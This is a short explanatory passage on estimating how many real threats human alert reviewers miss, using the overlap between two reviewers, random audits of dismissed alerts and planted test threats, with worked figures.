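In double review, two people judge the same alerts without seeing each other's answers. Cohen's kappa measures their agreement, but the overlap in the threats they find can also help to estimate how many both missed. Suppose that later investigation confirms 60 real threats among the first reviewer's escalations and 50 among the second's, with 40 in both groups. The second reviewer found 40 of the first reviewer's 60 threats, or two thirds. If the second reviewer also found two thirds of all the threats, the total is:

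50 ÷ (2/3) = 75

Together the two reviewers found 60 + 50 − 40 = 70, so they probably both missed about five. The estimate will be too low if they share a blind spot, for example because the same person trained them.

Random checks of dismissed alerts can reveal threats that reviewers missed. Even if the provider fully investigates 300 of its 5,000 dismissals and finds no real threats, up to about 50 of the 5,000 (1%) could still be misses. The detector flagged only 90 real threats, so reviewers could have dismissed more than half of them. Finding one miss in the sample would raise the highest plausible number to about 80. To lower it to 10, the provider would have to investigate about 1,500 dismissals without finding a miss.

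Measuring the miss rate takes far less work with planted cases. If reviewers catch all of 60 planted threats, the highest plausible miss rate is about 5%, which would mean missing four or five of the 90 real threats. But this works only if the planted threats are as hard to spot as real ones. The provider should therefore keep checking some dismissals at random and turn any miss it finds into a new planted case.
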